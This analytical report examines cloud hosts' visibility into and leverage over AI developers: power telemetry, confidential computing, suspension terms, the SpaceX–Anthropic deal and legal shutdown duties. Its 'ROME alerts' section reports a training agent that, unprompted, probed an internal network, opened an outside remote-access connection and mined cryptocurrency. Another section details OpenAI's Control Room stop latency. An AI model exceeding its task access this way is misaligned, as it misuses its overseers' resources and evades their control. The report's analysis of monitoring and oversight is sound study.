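The larger problem is that all the power data came from a simulation. The researchers took their model of training from earlier work on the stability of electricity grids, but had to build the model of inference themselves. In their simulated data centre, one job accounts for nine tenths of the AI power, which fits a building that a host has given over to one developer but poorly describes one with dozens of similar customers. The detector responds to any rhythm of about a second, so work other than training can also trigger it.

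Deliberate disguise lowers the accuracy of both the chip-based and the power-based methods.

Some real measurements can be compared with the simulation. Vercellino and colleagues recorded the power draw of training, fine-tuning and inference ten times a second, on up to 16 machines with four H100 chips each. They wanted to help engineers plan electricity supplies and did not test whether anyone could recognise training from its power draw. They also describe earlier research in cloud data centres, where training left only about 3% of the power capacity spare at its peaks, compared with about 21% for inference. This supports the idea that training and inference look different on a power meter, but not the 96% figure.

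Hyperscalers rarely publish their power data, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test on a frontier cluster. The hosts could repeat it with their own records. A landlord or an electricity company with a fast enough meter could too, because the method requires no access to the machines.

### Stored files and weights

Developers store their training data, code and weights on a host's systems, along with *checkpoints*, which are copies of the partly trained weights that let training resume after a fault. Encryption protects these files from a thief who steals a disk, but the host's systems can still unlock them if the host manages the key. If the developer keeps the key elsewhere, the host can see only how large the files are and when the developer reads or changes them.

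A host can still learn something from file sizes. Each weight commonly takes up two bytes, so a model with 400 billion weights makes a file of about 800 gigabytes. A host that saw such a file, and had estimated the training run at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, could work out that the developer had used about 15 trillion tokens. This estimate can easily be wrong, because many recent models use only some of their weights for each token and a checkpoint often contains data other than weights.

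Encrypted storage also stops protecting the weights once the model runs, because an ordinary chip can't calculate with them encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights, prompts and answers are unencrypted in a standard machine's memory. Anyone with enough control over the underlying system, or physical access to the machine, can read them.

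The developer's main protection is then its contract with the host. According to Heim and colleagues, hosts' terms forbid them to look at customers' data without permission, except to maintain the system or obey the law. Hosts typically also check which employees have looked at customer data and whether they were authorized to. Hosts have a reason to keep these promises, since a hyperscaler caught copying a competitor's weights would alarm its other customers. But the maintenance exception is broad, and a developer would find it hard to detect a breach. No hyperscaler is publicly known to have read a developer's weights in breach of its contract.

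Microsoft had no need to do this with OpenAI's weights, because its licence allowed far more than an ordinary hosting agreement would.

### Prompts and outputs on a managed model platform

On a managed model platform, the host's software receives a customer's prompt, passes it to the model, counts the tokens for billing and sends back the answer. The software normally has to handle the text in readable form. Microsoft's content filter for Grok, for example, couldn't work on unreadable text.

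How long the host keeps the customer's text, and whether its staff can look at it, depends largely on their agreement and varies between products. Google's preview of OpenAI's models began without immediate deletion, which implies that some customer data stayed on a server after use, but not that anyone was reading it.

Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS. AWS knows who the platform's customers are and how much they spend, but it doesn't need to read their prompts. If the service runs on AWS machines, AWS could still have technical access to the machines' memory, but reading that memory would be very different from running the platform's software.

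A model's outputs are valuable to a host that makes its own models, because a developer can improve a weaker model by training it on a stronger one's answers. The FTC staff found that at least one host had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. The host wrote that this could "accelerate our development efforts". The published study doesn't say whether the outputs came from customers' use of the model or the host's own, or whether the host carried out the plan. Another host was interested in getting its partner's data directly.

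### Confidential computing

*Confidential computing* uses hardware that keeps data encrypted while it is being processed, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The processor runs the developer's software in a protected area of memory, using keys that the host's software never has. The hardware also encrypts data moving between the processor and the AI chips, and between AI chips.

The developer still has to confirm that the machine is a genuine protected one, which it does through *attestation*. Before sending the weights, the developer asks the hardware for a signed report of the software loaded on it. It then checks the signature with the chip's manufacturer and compares the report with the software it expected. If either check fails, it doesn't send the weights.

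Developers used to have a good reason to avoid all this, because encryption can slow a model down. Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown in 2026 on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, switching the protection on and off and changing nothing else. Inference was about 1–3% slower when they had set up the software properly, but could be 30–40% slower with the standard settings. Training was 10–13% slower, which would add about a week to the 52-day run if the same held for a large cluster. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also reports a fairly steady slowdown on an older chip.

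Asad and Grunseid measured only speed. They assumed that the protection works and did not try to break it. They work for Confidential.ai, which probably has an interest in a low figure. They also tested only one machine and noted that connections between machines are harder to protect. That difficulty matters much more for training than for inference.

Confidential computing would hide the weights from a host but not the scale of the work. The host would still know how many chips it had rented out, and Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing left energy use the same or slightly lower. The host could therefore probably still detect training with a power meter.

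It also offers less protection when the host designed the chip. Attestation relies on the manufacturer's signature, which for a Trainium chip would be Amazon's, so Anthropic would be trusting its host to vouch for the host's own machine. The tests on Nvidia's chips don't show what Trainium or Google's TPU can do. On a managed platform, the host also runs the software inside the protected area, so a developer would need some way to check that this software didn't copy the weights or prompts.

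The technology may eventually make some work more visible. A developer could use it to prove to a host or regulator that it had run a certain safety evaluation, without revealing the model. Heim and colleagues considered this promising in 2024 but wrote that nobody had fully tested the methods in everyday use.

As of late 2026, Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support confidential computing, which adds little overhead to inference. Hosts were already offering it more widely in 2024. But there are no good public figures on how many AI developers use it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to run most of its models this way.

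### Information that partner hosts receive by contract

The hosts in the FTC study got much better information from their partners than power readings would have given them. The agreements gave hosts access to detailed specifications of new models, the methods developers used to build them, and the processes for testing and deploying them. An early proposal in one partnership included sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights", meaning ideas about how to train a model more effectively.

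Hosts gained some of this knowledge by working alongside developers. At least one partnership let one company's employees spend most of their time inside the other's teams. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. This contact also helped developers, who met regularly with their hosts' engineers to fix problems that were delaying their work.

Hosts also received business information. At least one could see how many customers its partner's own API had, and one received weekly figures on revenue trends. A host would normally know only what its partner earned on the host's platform. At least one contract explicitly required the developer to share financial and performance data, which one company in the study described as "very sensitive".

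Developers also had to explain what machines they would need in future. One host called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" that would help it plan its chips, networks and data centres. Anthropic, for example, helps Amazon design future Trainium chips. To tailor a chip to Claude, Amazon has to learn something about how Claude works.

This information could give a host more leverage in a dispute. A host that knows the developer's weekly revenue and the date by which it needs new chips can estimate how much a delay would hurt the developer. The developer may have no comparable information about the host's other customers.

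FTC staff warned that hosts might also use what they learned to build competing models, but did not report that any host had done so in breach of its agreement. A host would probably get earlier and clearer warning of a release from model specifications and capacity plans than from any telemetry.

### The ROME alerts

A host's security systems can detect problems that a developer has missed. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case from the training of ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar tasks. The developers were training it on Alibaba Cloud by letting it carry out tasks and rewarding success. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

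The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When they compared the times of the firewall's alerts with their own records, they found that the suspicious traffic occurred while the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address and used some of the chips to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks didn't require them.

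*Let It Flow* reports that the first sign of trouble came from the host's firewall, not from the developers' training data. The firewall detected the traffic but couldn't identify its cause, so the developers' records were also needed to explain it.

The alerts did not require anyone at Alibaba to read the model's weights or outputs. Alibaba Cloud's *introduction of intrusion protection principle* explains that the firewall checks the outside addresses that a customer's machines contact against a list of known threats. If customers choose to install the host's security agent, a monitoring program, it also regularly sends server login records to Alibaba Cloud for analysis.

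A host might know less about an independent customer that used its own security tools. Press reports describe ROME's developers as affiliated with Alibaba, so they may have relied on its services more than a competitor would.

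## What can a host shut off, and on what grounds?

A host that objects to what a customer is doing can remove one model from its catalogue, cut power to a whole building, or do something in between. Most of these actions are quick and need no special technology. They are also crude, because a host that rents out machines controls the machines and the customer's account but often can't tell which model is running.

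### From delisting to cutting the power

Heim and colleagues list several penalties short of a complete cut-off: slowing a customer's access, giving it fewer machines, stopping a single job, or fining it. A host that sells a developer's models can also stop selling them. The table lists actions from mildest to most severe, with rough estimates of how long each takes once a host has decided to act.

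| Action | Time to take effect | What stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting a model | Minutes, though hosts usually give months of notice | Sales of that model through that host | The developer's own service and other sellers |
| Refusing new capacity | Weeks or months | Growth and future training | Everything already running |
| Throttling | Minutes | Part of the service; training slows down | Weights, data and accounts |
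| Suspending an account | Minutes to hours | All work under that account | Stored files, though the developer may be locked out of them; copies elsewhere |
| Cutting power or network | Seconds to minutes | Everything on those machines, perhaps including other customers' work | Files on disk; copies elsewhere |

Refusing new capacity works slowly, but it is the easiest action for a host to defend. The host doesn't have to accuse the developer of anything or break a promise, and it can blame a shortage of chips.

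Throttling can greatly slow a training run. Suppose each training step takes one second, with 0.7 seconds for calculation and 0.3 seconds for the chips to exchange results. If the host cut the network to a third of its speed, the exchange would take 0.9 seconds and the whole step 1.6 seconds. A 52-day run would then take 83 days. The developer would notice the slow network but might struggle to prove that the host did it on purpose. There is no public record of a host throttling a leading developer in a dispute.

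Even a power cut destroys little of a developer's work. A developer that saves a checkpoint every hour loses at most an hour of training, plus the time it takes to restart. The weights are also easy to move. The 800-gigabyte file in the earlier example would take 11 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The main difficulty is finding thousands of chips to run the model on.

A host that shuts down a dangerous model can stop only the copies on its own machines, and no host can stop an open-weight model everywhere.

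### OpenAI's 35-second stop

A developer can target its own models much more precisely than a host can. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists this system as a research safeguard, along with sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems.

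*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how Control Room works. Monitoring software checks the reasoning and actions of models in training. When it finds something serious, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time that job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary record of earlier permissions, which takes time to update. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

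On a managed model platform, a host can turn off one model and leave other models and jobs running. A host that only rents out machines can't be this selective. When Heim and colleagues assessed the technology in 2024, they found that hosts could easily cut off a customer's account, but could not cut off a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. If stopping a model takes 35 seconds, one that writes 100 tokens a second could produce 3,500 more tokens in that time, enough for an agent to run several commands.

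OpenAI also built Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself fails. A commercial host would find this hard to copy, because it would soon lose customers if it stopped every customer's work whenever its monitoring broke.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but OpenAI's public services have separate shutdown arrangements. Control Room also works only if OpenAI is willing to use it. A host takes longer to target a shutdown, but its shutdown works even if the developer refuses to act or has lost control of its own systems.

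### Suspension under the standard terms

The three largest hosts publish standard contracts that give them broad rights to suspend customers. The table summarises the versions in force in 2025.

| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds for suspension | Security risk, possible harm to other customers, possible legal liability, fraud, any breach, unpaid bills | Breach of the acceptable-use policy, a threat to customer data, an unanswered infringement claim, unpaid bills | Breach of the acceptable-use policy, possible harm to the service or other customers, suspected intrusion, a legal duty |
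| Notice | AWS can suspend as soon as it gives notice | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act at once | 24 hours to correct a breach of the policy; none in urgent cases |
| Ending the contract without a reason | 30 days' notice | 60 days' notice, but existing subscriptions run on | 30 days' notice |
| Limit on the host's liability | About a year's fees for the service concerned | About a year's fees for the service concerned | About a year's fees |

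The AWS terms are the broadest. AWS can suspend a customer whose use of its services "could" expose AWS or anyone else to legal liability. Many AI developers are defending lawsuits over copyright or harm to users, so AWS could probably find grounds against most of them. Microsoft promises to suspend no more of a service than is reasonably necessary, which would help a developer that had broken the rules with only one product.

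The contracts exclude lost profits and revenue, which would make up most of a developer's losses if its service went down. This exclusion applies even to a developer that spends billions of dollars a year, for which the limit on liability seems generous. AWS customers also continue to owe fees during a suspension.

OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly have better terms than the standard contracts offer. A customer that spends billions negotiates its own agreement, which can narrow the grounds for suspension, lengthen the notice period or require senior executives to discuss a dispute first. These agreements are private, and the FTC staff's published study of three of them doesn't set out their suspension terms. The standard contracts are therefore a better guide to a small AI company's position than to a leading developer's.

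### SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX published the exit terms of its AI hosting deal with Anthropic because it had to describe the deal to investors before selling shares to the public. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. The capacity includes about 325,000 Nvidia chips, and Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total, but the companies have firmly committed to much less.

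After the first three months, either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The prospectus summary mentions no requirement to have a reason. SpaceX's original filing of 20 May, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, included the same 90-day notice term but not the three-month minimum.

Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic from SpaceX’s Data Center* reports that Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease, which fits three months plus 90 days, or about 180 days. Six months at the full price would cost $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure. Anthropic paid less than the full price in May and June, while SpaceX was still adding capacity.

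The exit right also helps Anthropic. The rent is the same as in the earlier example of a developer that leaves its machines idle, but Anthropic could stop paying it after 90 days. This makes the deal a much weaker minimum commitment than a three-year contract without an exit.

But Anthropic would probably suffer more from a sudden exit. OpenAI needed months to move its work to Azure, and few suppliers could replace 325,000 chips in 90 days. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, expected Anthropic to have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

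Musk claimed a right to take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI did harm. He wrote on X that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. In a later post, which Willison also quoted, he offered computing to AI companies "taking the right steps" and reserved the right to reclaim it if the AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

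It isn't clear that the contract contains this right. Euronews (2026) noted that the condition was missing from the press release and that nobody had confirmed it was in the agreement. SpaceX's investor summary of the agreements doesn't mention it either, although a summary can leave terms out.

SpaceX can already leave on 90 days' notice, so the clause would add something only if it let SpaceX act faster or during the first three months. In that case, it would matter a great deal how harm is defined and who applies the definition. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal. Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, told Roytburg there was an 80% chance the deal would still exist in two years, and attributed the remaining risk to Musk's history of changing his mind.

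SpaceX is at least as likely to want the machines for its own business. It now owns xAI and was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, and it told investors that the deal's structure permitted "reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives". Musk said in May that SpaceX could take capacity back if supply became "super tight" (Jain, 2026, *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*). Anthropic could therefore lose machines to a competing model even if it had done nothing wrong.

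In June, SpaceX also agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips to Google for $920 million a month, according to a passage of the prospectus quoted in robonomics's *SpaceX*. That is about $8,400 a month for each chip, while Anthropic pays about $3,800. Some of the difference may come from newer chips, so SpaceX couldn't necessarily charge Google's price for the chips Anthropic rents. But the comparison suggests that SpaceX might not lose much by asking Anthropic to leave, which makes a threat to do so more believable.

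SpaceX would lose a lot of money if it couldn't find a replacement tenant. It has already paid for the data centres, and its main remaining cost is electricity, so most of the rent is profit. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, told Roytburg that Musk would not want billions of dollars' worth of chips sitting idle.

The Google agreement has a similar exit clause, which lets either side leave on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. SpaceX therefore probably didn't design the clause to restrain Anthropic in particular.

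### Amazon and Parler, January 2021

AWS used its standard terms to suspend a customer, Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. On 9 January 2021, three days after rioters attacked the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account late the next day. Over the previous several weeks, AWS had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence, and it did not believe that Parler could remove such posts effectively.

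Parler went offline as planned. It lost its servers but kept its files, since AWS promised to preserve its data and help it move. John Matze, then Parler's chief executive, said the company had avoided Amazon's proprietary tools and might be down for up to a week. Avoiding those tools helped little, and Parler took about five weeks to return, because other suppliers had dropped it too and few other companies wanted it as a customer.

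Parler sued on 11 January and asked a federal court in Seattle to order AWS to restore its service. It argued that AWS had broken the contract by not giving it 30 days to fix the problem. It also accused AWS of conspiring with Twitter, another AWS customer, to remove a competitor.

Judge Barbara Rothstein refused Parler's request on 21 January. She noted that the contract let AWS suspend or terminate the service immediately in some circumstances, and that Parler had not denied breaking the rules. She called the evidence of a conspiracy with Twitter "dwindlingly slight". She also found that the public interest did not favour forcing AWS to host violent content in the weeks after the riot.

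The judge ruled only on a request for a temporary order, and Parler dropped the federal case in March and sued in state court instead. The ruling still suggests that a customer on standard terms shouldn't count on a court to restore its hosting quickly. Parler had been offline for ten days by the time the judge ruled, so even a victory would have come late.

An AI developer would have some advantages that Parler lacked. Its contract might require longer notice, and it might bring its host enough revenue to make a sudden suspension expensive. If the host sold a competing model, the developer would also have a more plausible claim of unfair competition than Parler did, since AWS did not run a social network.

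### Microsoft and Unit 8200, September 2025

Four years later, Microsoft withdrew some services from Israel's Ministry of Defence but kept it as a customer. The dispute concerned Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency.

Microsoft learned of the use from journalists. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The system intercepted calls across Gaza and the West Bank, and much of the data was stored in the Netherlands. After an earlier review, Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people.

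Microsoft opened a new review on 15 August. Its president, Brad Smith, said that the reviewers examined Microsoft's own records, including accounts, internal documents and messages, but did not read the customer's content because Microsoft had promised to keep it private. They found support for parts of the report, such as the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Smith said that Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians and that its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

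Microsoft acted 50 days after the first article. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings within days of publication and reportedly planned to put them on AWS. Microsoft stopped the unit from using its services but probably did not stop the surveillance. A developer with a few days' warning could copy its weights to another cloud far more easily, since they would take up a tiny fraction of the space the recordings did.

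The case also shows the risk of relying on hosts to find misuse. Microsoft had the data on its own machines but didn't look at it because it had promised privacy, and its business records became useful only after journalists had described what to look for. A host that promises an AI developer the same privacy would face a similar difficulty.

### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, proposed by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required large hosts to build an off switch. It passed the legislature in August 2024 but did not become law. The requirement would have applied to anyone operating a *computing cluster*, defined as connected machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second and a network faster than 100 gigabits a second.

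With chips that have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the threshold works out at:

**10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips**

Counting the faster 8-bit operations would halve that number to about 50,000 chips. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples would have been too small either way. Colossus 1, which has about 220,000 chips according to Roytburg, would have been large enough if its network connected them all.

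When a customer rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to check the customer's identity and business purpose, keep records, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. The operator would also have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the machines the customer was using to train or run its models.

The bill would have required operators to have a shutdown switch, without setting a rule for when to use it. Hosts can already cut off an account, so this requirement would probably have changed their written procedures more than their technology. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down their own covered models, so the host and the developer could each have shut down a model running on rented machines.

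Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them in risky settings. He did not single out the duty on hosts.

### What the law requires of hosts in late 2026

A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown duty for hosts.

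**United States.** No known federal law requires a host to be able to shut down a customer's AI model. Hosts must still follow general laws. They can't serve companies or people under US sanctions, they must report child sexual abuse material they find, and export controls can forbid them from helping some foreign customers train models for military use.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI went further by telling the Commerce Department to require hosts to report foreign customers who trained very large models. Heim and colleagues noted that the order and the proposed rules under it would have let the government make hosts restrict some accounts, but only where foreign customers were involved in malicious hacking. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

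In August 2026, lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Judging by its name alone, the bill could apply to developers, hosts or both.

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the *provider*, the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. A company that only rents out the machines is not a provider. A host can become one by retraining a model heavily enough. The one-third threshold for this in Microsoft's safety framework matches the European Commission's guidance.

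A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires a hosting company that suspends a customer over illegal content, or content that breaks its terms, to give the customer a clear statement of its reasons. The law was written with websites and posts in mind, so it is uncertain how far it covers a dispute over model weights. It would also not help a developer whose host refused to provide new chips.

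In all three places, then, the law leaves a host largely free to decide whether to shut off a developer, subject to its contract and competition law. Whether governments can order a host to do so is a separate matter.

### Should hosts enforce AI rules?

Heim and colleagues make the fullest case for giving hosts this job. Each large host serves several developers, so a regulator could reach most of the industry through a few firms that already control the machines. Governments similarly require airlines to refuse to board some passengers, and banks to check their customers and block illegal payments.

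A host can also act when a developer won't, for example if commercial pressure leads the developer to hide a dangerous training run or keep selling a model after serious incidents. If hosts were required to supply large amounts of computing only to developers with the necessary approvals, the rule would be hard to evade, at least in countries that adopted it.

The most serious objection is that hosts compete with their customers. A host that could suspend a developer on safety grounds could use that power to delay a competitor's launch under the pretext of caution. Musk's post about harm to humanity, in which he claimed the right to judge whether Claude was harmful, is an extreme example, because he heads the company that owns Grok. A few months earlier, in early 2026, Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to Euronews, and regulators on three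 continents investigated.

Heim and colleagues acknowledged the concern about competition but expected their proposals to have little effect on competition, because the rules would cover only the largest hosts and customers with very large workloads. However, those customers are the developers whose models compete most directly with the hosts' own, so even a narrow rule would apply where the conflict of interest is greatest.

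Hosts might also be too lenient. A host that shut off Anthropic could lose billions of dollars in revenue, and one that had invested in the company would reduce the value of its own stake. Suspending a small developer would cost much less. Hosts left to their own judgement might therefore be strict with small customers and lenient with large ones, even though the large ones train the most powerful models.

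A host can also easily shut off more than it intends to. If it can't see which model is causing the problem, it may have to suspend the developer's whole account, which would also cut off hospitals or banks that use the developer's other models. If the breach of the rules was minor, the suspension could do more harm than the breach.

Most of these problems are smaller if someone other than the host makes the decision. A regulator could decide that a developer had broken the law, and the host would only carry out the order, as a bank freezes an account after a court ruling. Heim and colleagues partly support this approach, calling for formal rules, an appeals process and a clear separation between detecting a violation and punishing it. They would also apply the rules to companies that train models on their own machines, so that Google could not escape a restriction it had to impose on Anthropic.

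But they also suggest that hosts could write AI safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them on their own initiative. That part of the proposal is much harder to defend, because the host would write the rule, judge the case and perhaps gain from the penalty. Parler and Unit 8200 both lost services in this way. Many people approved of the results, but neither customer could appeal to an independent body before the host acted.

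Emergencies are the hardest case because a regulator may need days to decide, while a model that is attacking other computers could do serious damage in minutes. A host could reasonably have the power to stop such a model at once, provided that the suspension expired within a few days unless an independent body confirmed it. The developer would still lose those days, and a host acting in bad faith might want only to delay a launch. The rule would therefore also need to make the host pay for any suspension it could not justify.

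## Does using several clouds weaken each host's power?

*Multicloud deployment* means running or selling the same model on the clouds of two or more hosts. The main argument for it is that a developer that loses one host keeps the machines it rents from the others, so each host should have less leverage over it. Anthropic is the best test of this argument because it runs Claude on machines from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and it had to describe those deals to investors before its shares began trading in November 2026.

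Its filings support a modest version of the argument. Using several clouds reduces what any one host can take away, but the benefit depends heavily on whether the other hosts have spare machines, and they currently have few.

### What Anthropic has promised its hosts

Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times over the next three weeks. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, took these minimum commitments from the 2 November amendment and calculated the yearly averages.

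| Host | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic owes these sums "regardless of actual usage" (filing quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. It can end any of the three agreements only if the host commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver.

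The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had then committed to computing and infrastructure. The first filing had suggested a total of roughly $800 billion, and by the amendment of 10 November it was $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with payments running to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Anthropic may never pay some of this. About $213.8 billion of the earlier total is for deals that can be cancelled or that depend on a supplier first finding money, buildings or permits (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026).

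Anthropic told investors that its ability to build and release models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It also warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs", and that what they learn about its business "could inform their competitive strategies". Anthropic was describing possible risks and did not report that any host had done these things.

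The filing leaves out the terms that matter most for releases. Rijo (2026) lists the filing's 33 exhibits by type in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. They include financing agreements with Amazon and Google and a lease for chips, but no cloud hosting contract. So investors can see what Anthropic owes if it uses too little, but not when a host may suspend the company or whether any host has a parity clause.

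### The cost of losing one host of three

Suppose a host supplies a share *s* of a developer's computing capacity and then withdraws. Let *r* be the spare capacity that the other hosts could provide, also as a share of the developer's total. Then:

**capacity lost = s − min(s, r)**

The formula uses the smaller of *s* and *r* because the other hosts can't replace more capacity than the developer has lost. Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's minimums make up 44%, 40% and 16% of their total. If these were also their shares of Anthropic's capacity, and *r* were 5%, losing Google would reduce that capacity by 44 − 5 = 39 percentage points. A developer with a single host and the same spare capacity available elsewhere would lose 95 points.

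The last column of the table allows for the fact that some work is worth more than other work, as explained below.

| Host that withdraws | Share of capacity | Capacity lost, r = 5 | Capacity lost, r = 20 | Value lost, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44 | 39 | 24 | 22 |
| Amazon | 40 | 35 | 20 | 19 |
| Microsoft | 16 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| A sole host | 100 | 95 | 80 | 78 |

In the bargaining formula, the developer's disagreement payoff depends partly on how much capacity it keeps in a dispute. It would keep 5 points in a dispute with a sole host and 61 in a dispute with Google, so Google would have to settle for a much smaller concession than a sole host would.

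But each of the three hosts can make a demand. With *r* at 5, the losses add up to 39 + 35 + 11 = 85 points, not much less than 95. In this simple version, each extra host reduces the total by only the 5 points of spare capacity, so splitting the work three ways mostly divides the same leverage among more companies.

That is probably too pessimistic, because it treats every machine as equally valuable. A developer that lost a third of its machines would keep serving its best customers and cancel its least promising experiments. Suppose that value rises with the square root of capacity, so that half the machines produce about 71% of the value. Losing 39 points of capacity then removes 22 points of value, and the three losses add up to 47, compared with 78 for a sole host. The square root is only an illustration, but diminishing returns of some kind are very likely. They are a stronger argument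 for using several clouds than the subtraction is.

### Why commitments are a poor guide to capacity

The 44%, 40% and 16% shares are based on spending commitments that cover different periods. Averaged per year, Google accounts for 48% of the combined minimum, Amazon 32% and Microsoft 20%. Microsoft's contract started in November 2026, so its share of the capacity in use before then may have been far smaller. The amount of computing a dollar buys also varies by chip, and Anthropic can spend more than the minimum with any of the three hosts.

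Leaving out SpaceX matters more. Its deal with Anthropic has grown since May to as much as $120.5 billion. Zinner puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, more than the yearly minimums of Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. From early 2027, either side can give 90 days' notice to end the deal.

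SpaceX may already be Anthropic's largest supplier by cost. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, and $5.0 billion of its compute came under short-term commitments. SpaceX earned $5.0 billion that quarter from a customer it didn't name, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that the two $5.0 billion figures matched but didn't treat the match as proof.

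If the two sums are the same money, about half of Anthropic's computing bill went to SpaceX. SpaceX's share of the machines would be smaller, because short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than long-term compute, as Anthropic told investors. Even if SpaceX supplied 35% of the machines, losing it would mean a 30-point drop with *r* at 5. Although Anthropic has several hosts, it may depend heavily on the one that can leave soonest.

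### How much could the other hosts absorb?

The 5% figure is invented, but Anthropic's recent buying suggests that the real one is low. A company with plenty of idle machines would not pay extra for $5.0 billion of short-term compute. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this purchase, along with charges for matching donations, helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

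Anthropic is short of computing capacity partly by choice. According to EconoTimes, Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a slow-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. This policy helps protect Anthropic from owing hosts more than it can pay, but it leaves less capacity to fall back on if a host withdraws. Raising *r* from 5 to 20 would mean paying for another 15% of capacity, or about $5.9 billion a year at the third quarter's rate of spending.

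The hosts have their own shortages. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late. Anthropic warned in its amendment that some suppliers need to borrow before they can build, so capacity might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on a site. A developer that adds a host in financial difficulty gains little capacity it can count on.

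By this measure, however, a long notice period can reduce the loss as much as adding another host. If Anthropic could find 5 more points of capacity each month, 90 days' notice would raise *r* from 5 to 20, and the loss from Google's withdrawal would fall from 39 points to 24.

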